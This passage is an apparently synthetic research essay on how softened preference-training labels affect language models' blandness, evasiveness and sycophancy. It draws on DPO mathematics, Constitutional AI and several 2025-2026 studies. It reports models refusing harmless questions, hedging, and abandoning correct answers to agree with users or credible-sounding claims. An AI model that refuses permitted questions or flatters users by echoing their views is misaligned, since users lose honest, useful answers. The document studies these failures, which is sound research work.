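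A habit of giving bland answers could develop with or without softening. Targets based on vote shares still favor the majority choice when the vote splits 58 to 42. Softening the contested pairs leaves the training signal from the clear pairs unchanged and only reduces the influence competing with it.

### What the model was already inclined to write

Softening leaves a model's answers on contested questions closer to the reference model's habits, so they become bland only if those habits are bland.

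*Value Drifts* (2025) traces how models acquire their stances on questions of value during post-training. The models learned these stances by imitating example answers, and later training on widely used preference datasets changed them little or not at all. Preference training did shift the stances when the researchers used artificial datasets built to have a wide gap between the values in the two answers. Softening an ordinary preference dataset may therefore have little effect on a model's opinions, because training on the original dataset would hardly have changed them.

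How much variety a model loses in preference training also depends on its earlier training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models first imitated reasoning and answers from two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and then imitated a wider range of sources. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

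| Models | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, but the Instruct models also had more variety before DPO. The two groups used different preference data, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. On value-laden prompts from PRISM, the Think models lost 78% of the base model's variety.

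These figures measure how similar the outputs are, and the creative writing results show that outputs can be similar without being bland. The final Think model's stories were much more varied in wording than the base model's but much more alike in meaning. A language model judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

Typicality bias can strengthen a habit the reference model already has. *Verbalized Sampling* treats the reward as the answer's true merit plus t × ln π_ref(y), where t measures how much judges like typical text. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

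π_ref(y)^(1 + t/β) × e^(merit/β).

Suppose a bland answer and a specific one have equal merit, the reference model is three times as likely to give the bland one, and t equals beta. Training makes the bland answer nine times as likely. Using vote shares as targets doesn't prevent this, because the votes already reflect voters' preference for typical text.

Changing the drift penalty can work in the opposite direction. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the usual penalty over-represents the majority when groups' preferences conflict, and proposes splitting it into a bonus for spreading probability over many answers and a separate pull toward the reference model. If the bonus has weight w and the pull has weight β, the solution is proportional to

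π_ref(y)^(β/w) × e^(r/w).

If w is twice β and two answers earn equal rewards, a nine-to-one preference for one of them falls to three to one. A developer can therefore weaken an inherited habit of bland answers without changing the training targets.

### How Llama became neutral

In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Training a classifier on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress had already revealed a direction in the post-trained version's internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic text. Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured where each opening fell along that direction.

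The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), while the Instruct version's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07). The base model generated text that called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version's text called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and offered a summary of arguments for and against.

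Tam then altered the models' internal activity while they wrote, pushing it toward themes such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. The base model's text shifted toward those themes, but the Instruct version's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training kept the model's knowledge of partisanship but stopped that knowledge from affecting its output under normal conditions.

The Instruct version's reply on abortion begins like the bland answer about cars and continues like the balanced one. Tam describes the replies as neutral and as covering several perspectives, but did not score how specific they were. Tam also used a non-political control prompt about cooking a steak. The base model recommended searing the steak and finishing it in the oven, while the Instruct version began by calling it a matter of personal preference, then listed several methods. Tam treats the two replies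 as similar, but only the base model recommended a particular method, so the hedging may have spread beyond politics.

The study covers one model, and its design allows several explanations. Because the classifier learned from the Instruct version's activity, Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions. Given the start of a sentence, a base model is also likely to continue in the same voice, whereas an assistant treats it as a request. The comparison also spans all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of imitating examples from the effect of DPO.

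Llama's neutrality did not require soft targets, since Meta used hard labels for DPO. But Meta also dropped pairs with weak preferences, and without a second model trained on all the pairs for comparison, we cannot tell whether this filtering made the answers less committed.

### When training for agreement produced specific statements

If pleasing a divided group leads to blandness, a model trained to write statements that everyone can accept should be especially bland. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained such a model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 possible consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict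 how much they would agree with each statement, and the system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the winning statements were so generic that anyone would agree with them. They left some participants' opinions out of the model's input without telling the participants. Those who were excluded agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. If the statements had been platitudes, both groups should have agreed with them equally.

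The difference is modest, so the statements may still have contained some generic material, but they could also be quite definite. In one group, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine and a third wanted them lowered to reduce pollution and deaths. The model's statement was that the current limits were appropriate and that enforcement near schools should be stricter. When a group had started out divided, every member at least mildly agreed with the chosen statement in 41% of rounds.

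The system had an advantage that softening doesn't provide. Its reward model received each person's opinion as input, so it could predict that one person would like a statement and another would not. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. The researchers also chose the example statements for fine-tuning by their quality ratings, ignoring agreement, to keep a range of stances. The experiment shows that training for broad approval can produce specific text, at least when the model has the opinions of the people whose approval is sought.

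### Neutrality as a policy

Companies also ask for neutral answers. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions on a disputed topic fairly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on issues such as abortion and, by default, keep its own opinions to itself, but adds that this does not excuse false balance. Both companies ask for something close to the balanced reply about cars, but a model that follows such a policy badly may produce the bland one.

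Written instructions can change a model's style without further training. In UltraFeedback, each model answered under a randomly chosen principle. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest, compared with one to be helpful, raised the odds of a "not X but Y" construction by 34% and lowered those of "not only X but Y" by 32%. So if a company changed its instructions in the same release in which it softened its training targets, the new instructions could make answers more guarded, and users could not tell which change was responsible.

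A neutrality policy can also change which comparisons are contested. If the guidelines require judges to prefer whichever answer presents both sides fairly, judges who disagree about cars may all choose the same balanced reply. The vote is then nearly unanimous, so the developer has no reason to soften the target, which stays near 1, and the model learns from that comparison to withhold its opinion.

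## Whether softening makes models evasive

A model that declines to give an opinion on the car ban can still explain what each side wants. An evasive model doesn't answer a question that it could have answered. Other replies can look evasive because they also don't give users what they asked for.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Evasive | Asked whether the city should ban cars, the model says it would rather not discuss local politics |
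| Warranted refusal | Asked how to disable the cameras that enforce the ban, the model declines and explains how to appeal a fine |
| Honest abstention | Asked how many shops on one street will close, the model says it has no way of knowing |
| Request for clarification | Asked for a letter to the council about the ban, the model asks whether the user supports it |

Each of the last three depends on a real obstacle. Without one, as when a model claims not to know something it could easily explain, the reply is evasive. People will disagree about some cases because they disagree about what is harmful. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two language models also gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples they judged.

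*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the assistant declines, openly or implicitly, to carry out the central request. A reply that attempts the request with warnings, or reports that the request is impossible, is not a refusal. This definition separates refusals from honest abstention, but it puts the reply about the cameras in the same class as the reply about local politics. To count evasive replies, a researcher also has to decide whether each refusal was justified.

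### Refusing without hedging

A model can refuse without hedging or hedge without refusing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user had asked. Of those replies, 90% refused explicitly and 39% gave some other substantive help. The classifier found no hedges in any of them.

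Li and colleagues define a hedge as a phrase that makes the refusal itself less certain, such as "I may not be able to do it". They looked for hedges only in replies that did not comply, so their result doesn't show how often models hedge when they answer. The result also depends on a classifier, and they could not check how well it spots hedges because human coders found none in the validation sample. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked one hedge in 75 replies. Most of the refusals were probably warranted, since the prompts were harmful. Still, the replies show that refusals can be quite unambiguous, so a measure of hedging could entirely miss an increase in evasiveness.

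Automatic judges can also count replies as refusals when they are not. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a judge labelled 218,901 replies from 26 models as refusals, but a later check flagged 36.5% of them as probably not genuine. For two of the models, the judge had often mistaken long, hedged, off-topic text for refusals. Some of that text may still have been evasive, since changing the subject is one way to avoid a question. People also find such cases hard to classify. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators disagreed about replies that complied only in part.

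### How a habit of refusing could survive

The argument that softening makes models evasive applies to a model that already refuses too often. Judges compare its refusals with answers, and on difficult questions a narrow majority prefers the answers. Training on hard labels treats that majority as unanimous and removes the tendency to refuse too often. Soft targets give a weaker training signal, so more of that tendency remains.

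A model can pick up such a habit by imitating example answers. *CompOrca* (2026) collected five automated judgements on each of 4.2 million training examples, and all five marked the reply as non-compliant in about 54,000 of them (1.28%). In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained only on example answers in Hausa wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding preference training with DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. Preference training can therefore reduce unnecessary refusals, which the argument depends on.

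The strength of the training also matters. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used example answers to teach small models to refuse harmful requests, then trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback, using hard labels. Before DPO, the models refused almost nine in ten of these requests. The refusal rate then fell by 24 to 38 percentage points, depending on what text, if any, the researchers had added at the end of the models' initial training. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, made the drop smaller.

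That fits the argument, but a lower learning rate weakens the effect of every comparison, whereas softening mainly affects the contested ones. Lu and colleagues also found that refusals fell when they trained models only to calculate greatest common divisors. Refusals fell by 17 points in a model whose initial training ended with ordinary web text and by 6 points in one whose initial training ended with text about safety. The divisor training included no comparisons between answers and refusals, so unrelated training may reduce refusals even when the developer softens every contested comparison. These tests mostly measured warranted refusals, though the model that kept more of them also refused more harmless requests.

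### A vote of 55 to 45 in each direction

The argument also assumes that the majority prefers the answer. When judges split over whether a model should comply, as they did in about 5% of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues read, the majority may prefer the refusal. A hard label then strengthens the model's tendency to refuse, and softening the label reduces that effect.

Suppose a user asks which of two candidates for mayor has the better plan for the city centre. One reply compares the plans, and the other declines to discuss politics. The reference model declines 80% of the time. Judges split 55 to 45, with ten votes on each pair, so the reward gap is 0.66 with majority labels and 0.20 with vote shares, as in the earlier example of familiar answers. The table shows how often the trained model would decline at the optimum if the same gap separates every answer from every refusal.

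| Preferred by 55% of judges | Beta | Majority labels | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the plans | 0.1 | 0.6% | 35% |
| Comparing the plans | 1 | 67% | 77% |
| Declining | 0.1 | More than 99.9% | 97% |
| Declining | 1 | 89% | 83% |

When most judges want the plans compared, softening leaves the model much more evasive than hard labels would at the smaller beta, though its rate of declining still falls far below the initial 80%. When most judges prefer that it declines, softening makes it only slightly less evasive than hard labels would, because the majority vote and the model's original tendency both favor declining. Dropping the pairs would leave the rate at 80% unless other comparisons changed it.

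Judges may also prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal. Li and colleagues cite *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) as finding that users dislike unexplained refusals more than replies that give safe general information but withhold dangerous details. If nearly all judges share this preference, the comparison isn't contested, and the model learns to give the more informative reply with or without soft targets.

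### Constitutional AI and its softened labels

The closest historical evidence comes from Anthropic's early assistants. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that an assistant trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness often refused controversial questions. When asked about the best career path for a woman, it replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this". After one objectionable message, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

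Bai and colleagues trace the problem to the raters' instructions. Anthropic had asked raters to choose the more harmless reply, and a refusal counts as harmless even when the question is harmless. They add that telling raters to pick the more harmful reply at each step of a conversation may also have contributed. Softening to the vote share might not have helped, because raters who all follow an instruction that favours refusals agree with one another, and the target stays near 1. For the tests in the 2022 paper, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The older assistant then scored only slightly better on harmlessness than one trained purely to be helpful, a much smaller lead than in the earlier tests.

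A more recent experiment confirms that changing the labels can change how often a model refuses. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two sources of labels for the same 443 pairs. Refusal rates differed by 5.1 percentage points on harmless prompts but barely changed on toxic ones. The labels that led to fewer refusals also led to more replies that hit the length limit, so some of the extra answers may have been incomplete. The experiment did not compare soft labels with hard ones.

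Constitutional AI replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model guided by written principles. A helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and revised its answers, and the researchers trained a new model on the revisions. The new model wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts. A feedback model read each pair with a principle and chose the less harmful reply. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

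The feedback model's choices came as probabilities, which Bai and colleagues could use directly as soft labels or round to 0 or 1. Soft labels gave "much better results". They suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices given 80% probability were right about 80% of the time.

The researchers also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually committed it to one reply, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Models trained on these probabilities gave more extreme responses, so the researchers clamped them, moving any probability outside a fixed range to the nearest end. Clamping to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping to between 40% and 60% helped more. They used the narrower range for the main results with written reasoning.

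This severely over-softened the targets. If the feedback model was 99% sure that one reply was less harmful, the target became 0.6, the same as for a six-to-four vote. Most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1, so the effect was close to replacing every hard harmlessness label of 1 with 0.6 and every 0 with 0.4. Yet Bai and colleagues describe the models trained with the new method as "virtually never evasive". In the published samples, the version with written reasoning answered the question about careers and explained why Black and Brown people are overrepresented in American prisons, which the older assistant had refused to discuss.

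So strongly softened labels do not have to make a model evasive. It doesn't follow that they made this one less evasive, because Anthropic changed several things at once:

- **Starting point:** Reinforcement learning began from a model trained on revised answers, which were already rarely evasive. The older type of assistant started from a model trained only to predict text.
- **Source of the labels:** A language model judged harmlessness instead of people whose instructions had favoured refusals.
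- **Principles:** Some of them told the feedback model to avoid preachy or overreactive replies.

Bai and colleagues describe the benefits of soft and clamped labels only qualitatively, and do not report how often models trained on each kind of label refused. The "extreme responses" may have been long lectures or harsh replies rather than refusals. The paper notes that too much training made some models overly harsh.

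Clamping also softened all the harmlessness comparisons that used written reasoning, including the clearest ones, rather than only the contested ones. If the human helpfulness comparisons kept hard labels, this changed the balance between the two goals. With hard labels throughout, harmlessness would supply about 57% of the total push at the first step of reward-model training. With a harmlessness target of 0.6, its share would fall to about 21%. The models may have behaved better because helpfulness counted for more, which a developer could achieve without softening by using fewer harmlessness comparisons.

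A model can also stop being evasive and become bland. The new assistant answered the question about careers by recommending "any career they are passionate about", then listed fields from engineering to law. Some overtrained models told users they were valid and valued in most of their replies to provocative prompts. Such a model would look much improved if evaluators counted only refusals.

### Later tests of the same choice

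Later work supports part of Anthropic's reasoning about labels. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning makes a model judge's probabilities more extreme, and that this can make its judgements worse. Soft labels also remained in use. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the feedback model's probabilities as targets when training reward models to discourage statements such as those expressing a desire for power. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a similar way to label pairs of summaries.

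*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the method on a smaller scale. Applying Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B improved harmlessness by 40% but reduced helpfulness by 9%. The training also damaged the quality of the model's output, so the loss of helpfulness does not necessarily mean that the model refused more often.

The closest newer test is in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on safety comparisons with conservative DPO and compared two ways of softening the targets. The first method sets each pair's target from the difference between two safety scores, which a small classifier computes from the model's internal activity. With the paper's settings, a difference of 0.1 gives a target of 0.68 and a difference of 0.5 gives 0.98, so pairs that the classifier can barely tell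 apart get much softer targets than clear ones. The second method uses the same fixed target for every pair.

Deng and colleagues tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound unsafe, and had GPT-4o sort the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance. Models trained with the fixed target tended to give more partial refusals than those trained with targets set for each pair. The researchers suggest that a fixed target adds noise, which makes ambiguous responses more likely. If so, softening every comparison may make a model more evasive than softening only the contested ones.

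Partial refusals also became more common when the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest safety score. This method does not change the training targets, so softening is not the only possible cause. A partial refusal can be a good reply to an unsafe prompt. The targets also reflected a classifier's confidence rather than a divided vote. The finding comes from comparing two kinds of soft target, so it does not show whether models trained on either would be more evasive than models trained on hard labels.

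The safety scores in the same study don't show whether softening made the model more evasive. On harmful prompts, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe replies 21.4% of the time after training with soft, pair-by-pair targets, compared with 22.8% after ordinary DPO on data built with the same classifier. But when a user asked how to get a fake ID, the model trained with soft targets replied that there was no such thing as a fake identification card. Both automatic safety judges rated this deflection as safe.

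Uniform softening was associated with more partial refusals in this study but with almost no evasiveness in Constitutional AI. The difference might come from how evasive the starting models were. In Constitutional AI, the same model wrote both replies in each harmlessness pair and was the starting point for reinforcement learning. That model was already rarely evasive, so even a weak training signal toward the better reply had little evasiveness to overcome.

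## Whether softening makes models more sycophantic

A model can answer every question and still fail its users by repeating their own opinions to them. For example, a sycophantic model might argue against the car ban to a shopkeeper who calls it madness and for it to a cyclist who calls it overdue, although neither has offered any evidence.

### Agreement for good reasons

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveys experts on the term and calls it a fragmented construct. Some behaviours that resemble sycophancy are reasonable.

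Courtesy is a matter of tone, so a model can tell the shopkeeper that the worry is understandable and still say that the effect on trade depends on how many customers come by car. Researchers can vary tone and agreement separately. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), every version of an assistant had the same instructions on tone and style, but one affirmed the participant's views, another stayed neutral, and in two of the paper's studies a third challenged them.

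Tailoring fits the content to the user's circumstances. The shopkeeper may need to know about delivery permits and the cyclist about new lanes, but both should get the same account of how the ban would affect air quality.

A user's opinion can also be evidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure of one of two answers, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions prefers the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds should fall from 19:1 to about 8:1, so it should become less sure but keep its answer. *BASIL* (2025) uses a Bayesian framework to separate this kind of updating from sycophancy.

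Sycophancy is hard to separate in practice from updating on evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave four frontier models questions they could already answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed the claim to a credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, so the prospect of the user's approval was probably not the main cause.

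In a further test, half of the claims corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. So a softened model that gave in to users less often might just be harder to correct.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) points out that sycophancy is hard to measure when there is no right answer, as with contested questions. A reader can't tell whether an argument against the ban is sycophantic from its text alone. The evidence comes from changing only the user's stated view and seeing how the answer changes.

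### When a cue settles a close question

Softening could let such cues decide more answers, because it weakens a pressure that competes with them. Suppose the reference model leans toward whatever view the user states, at odds of 2.7 to 1. It then argues for the ban 73% of the time with the cyclist and 27% of the time with the shopkeeper. Judges compare the car-ban answers on prompts that don't reveal the user's view, and split six to four in favour of the ban. If the resulting reward gap applies equally to both users, the trained model argues for the ban this often at the optimum:

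| Target | Cyclist, β = 1 | Shopkeeper, β = 1 | Cyclist, β = 0.1 | Shopkeeper, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels from ten judges (gap 1.34) | 91% | 58% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Vote share of 0.6 (gap 0.41) | 80% | 36% | 99% | 95% |
| Over-softened to 0.51 (gap 0.04) | 74% | 28% | 80% | 35% |

At a beta of 1, replacing majority labels with vote shares widens the difference between the two users from 33 to 45 percentage points. At a beta of 0.1, the difference is only 4 points with vote shares, but over-softening to 0.51 raises it to 45. Under these assumptions, the prediction is correct.

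However, the model trained on majority labels resists the shopkeeper only because it argues for the ban to nearly everyone. It would score well on a test of sycophancy even though it argues only one side of a disputed question. A balanced answer would be neither sycophantic nor one-sided, but nothing in this calculation makes such an answer more likely.

The result also depends on how strongly the reference model leans toward the user, and it assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the user's view. That assumption may be wrong, because judges see the prompt as well as the answers.

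### How much agreement comes before preference training

Reference models seem to favor the user's views. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In one of their three benchmarks, the model is given a description of a user's background and beliefs, then chooses between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. A model unaffected by this description would match the user's view about half the time. After training on example answers but before preference training, the models matched it 80% to 92% of the time.

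Across all the benchmarks, this earlier stage produced at least 92% of the sycophancy score found after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The 73% lean in the car-ban example is therefore modest, and a softened model that stays close to its reference model will probably stay sycophantic.

The benchmark overstates how often users would notice sycophancy, because Yang and colleagues left out replies that took no clear side. A model that usually gave balanced answers could still get a high score from the few in which it took a side. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the example data, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from that training.

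### How preference training can amplify agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training makes models more sycophantic. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One answer agrees, while another explains that muscle cannot turn into fat.

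Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not. The analysis starts from the optimum of the usual training objective, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and then divides by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues use the inverse convention for beta, so their 10 is 0.1 here.) Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers. The trained model's rate of agreement is therefore the reference model's average of A × e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate of agreement leaves

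change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is also taken over the reference model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. The same formula works for any trait an answer can have, so it also applies to questions such as the car ban, where the user's view isn't false.

With only two kinds of answer, the formula becomes

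change in agreement = s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here s is the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among answers that agree and answers that correct the user. Suppose the reward r is 0.2 higher for every agreeing answer than for every correction, and β is 0.1. A model that started by agreeing 30% of the time ends at 76%, but one that started at 2% ends at only 13%. The same rewards therefore lead to less sycophancy in a model that already gives the right answer reliably.

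When beta is large enough that training changes the model only slightly, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common. When beta is small, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth gets 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, so at a beta of 10 training makes it slightly more common. At a beta of 1, training makes the rare high-reward corrections so much more common that agreement becomes less common.

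### Mixed pairs and the statistic B

The rewards come from judges, and Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to one kind of comparison. In a mixed pair, one answer agrees with the user's false view and the other corrects it. If P is the share of judges who prefer the agreeing answer, the statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P)).

Each term is the reward gap that would reproduce the vote on that pair. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes exactly, B equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrections. A positive B then means gentle preference training will increase sycophancy.

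B can be negative even when agreeing answers get most of the votes, because a few pairs in which they lose by a lot can outweigh many in which they win by a little. Suppose agreeing answers get 60% of the votes in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth. They get 54% of the votes overall, yet B is −0.09. B can also mislead when no single set of scores fits the votes. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07.

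Judges might favour agreement because it sounds supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that if judges share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Training on vote shares would not remove such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about judges working under stressful conditions. If those conditions push judgements in the same direction, collecting more votes does not average the effect away. The paper proposes a hypothesis but does not test it.

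Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

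The researchers then tested whether this difference predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Larger values of N led to more sycophantic choices on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and to fewer on the other prompts. They had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the pattern did not come from scoring the same texts twice.

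The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The reward models were fairly old and small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters). The instructions to support the user may also have produced more encouraging text, which a reward model could score higher for its style. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, yet a public model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting version. Large gaps on a minority of prompts could explain this, as could a difference between the reward models involved.

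### What softening does to B

Shapira and colleagues do not discuss soft targets. What follows is an inference from their result, and no experiment has tested it.

Softening moves the training targets on mixed pairs closer to even, so it weakens whatever preference for or against agreement the model learns from the judges. Vote shares therefore produce less sycophancy than majority labels when judges lean toward agreement, and more when they lean toward correction. In the earlier example, ten judges each have a 55% chance of preferring one answer, and beta is 0.1. If they lean toward the agreeing answer, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training agrees 99.7% of the time after training on majority labels and 76% after training on vote shares. If they lean toward the correction, the rates are 0.06% and 5%.

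In both cases, B keeps its sign. Shrinking the log-odds of every pair by the same factor shrinks B by that factor. But ordinary label smoothing shrinks strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. In the example with nine narrow wins and one heavy defeat, smoothing the vote shares with α = 0.1 changes 0.6 to 0.58 and 0.01 to 0.108. B rises from −0.09 to +0.08, so the reward switches from favouring correction to favouring agreement, even though the developer applied the same smoothing to every pair.

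Softening only some of the mixed pairs can raise or lower B. Suppose the user who asks about muscle and fat can get an agreeing answer, a patient correction or a curt correction. The reference model agrees 30% of the time and gives each correction 35% of the time. The first two columns of figures below show the targets for the agreeing answer against each correction, and the last two show how often the trained model would agree at the optimum.

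| Case | Against patient correction | Against curt correction | B | Agreement, β = 1 | Agreement, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, vote shares | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.27 | 16% | Under 0.01% |
| First, curt pair softened | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.59 | 15% | Under 0.01% |
| Second, vote shares | 0.35 | 0.6 | −0.11 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Second, patient pair softened | 0.45 | 0.6 | +0.10 | 31% | 10% |

In the first case, judges clearly prefer a patient correction to an agreeing answer, but they prefer the agreeing answer to a curt correction. The developer treats the second comparison as contested and softens its training target from 0.7 to 0.55. This removes much of the reward for agreement but keeps the full reward for patient correction, so the model becomes slightly less sycophantic.

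In the second case, the developer softens the pair in which judges preferred the correction, and sycophancy increases. At a beta of 1, the model agrees more often than it did before preference training. At a beta of 0.1, it agrees less often than before, despite the positive B, because the patient correction still has the highest reward of the three answers. Even so, softening raises its rate of agreement from 0.2% to 10%.

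A vote share of 0.6 is far from settled, so a developer who chose pairs by vote share would have softened both pairs in the second case. A developer who chooses by topic, for instance by softening everything tagged as health advice, is more likely to make the mistake. But choosing by vote share can also go wrong. If one mixed pair in ten has a vote share of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.4, B is −0.15. Softening the nine contested pairs to 0.48 raises B to +0.15.

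Whether softening increases or reduces sycophancy therefore depends on whether judges favor agreement over correction more in the contested mixed pairs than in the rest. None of the soft-label experiments sorted pairs this way. A developer could check the direction before training by having a model label which answers endorse the user's view, then computing B with and without softening.

B also describes one prompt at a time. If the settled and contested pairs come from different prompts, softening the contested ones changes the balance only to the extent that the reward model generalises what it learns about agreement across prompts. Real reward models do generalise across prompts, but nobody has measured how much they do so for agreement.

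Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false view. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification is β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative. If every agreeing answer earns 0.2 more reward than every correction, the penalty is 0.2. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. It also depends on knowing which views are false, so it offers little help with the car ban.

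### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

B can be calculated only when agreement is visible in the answers. Sycophancy in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 seems to have come from comparisons that contained almost no agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different replies, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards.

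Only 4% of the preference data was multi-turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. A language model judge scored every pair, and by its scores 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's view. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen 10.6% of the time. A vote share of 0.106 on every such pair would make B about −2.1, so the visible mixed pairs should have made the model less sycophantic.

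Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the data, Qwen3-32B had written every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gave in to 13.6% of challenges and the smaller one to 0.6%. DPO apparently taught the student model the differences between these two models, including the difference in how often they gave in, which the individual answers did not reveal.

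Several controlled experiments support this explanation:

- **Reversed labels:** With the small model's answers as the chosen ones, the student gave in to only 0.6% of challenges.
- **Other teachers:** Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.
- **Other objectives:** Six other ways of training on chosen and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Imitating the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.
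- **Filtering:** Removing the 60,000 examples most closely associated with the behaviour had little effect, although the same method had worked well on a different behaviour.

After DPO on the reversed labels, the model's accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers were cut off before they named an option. It also switched its answer 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option.

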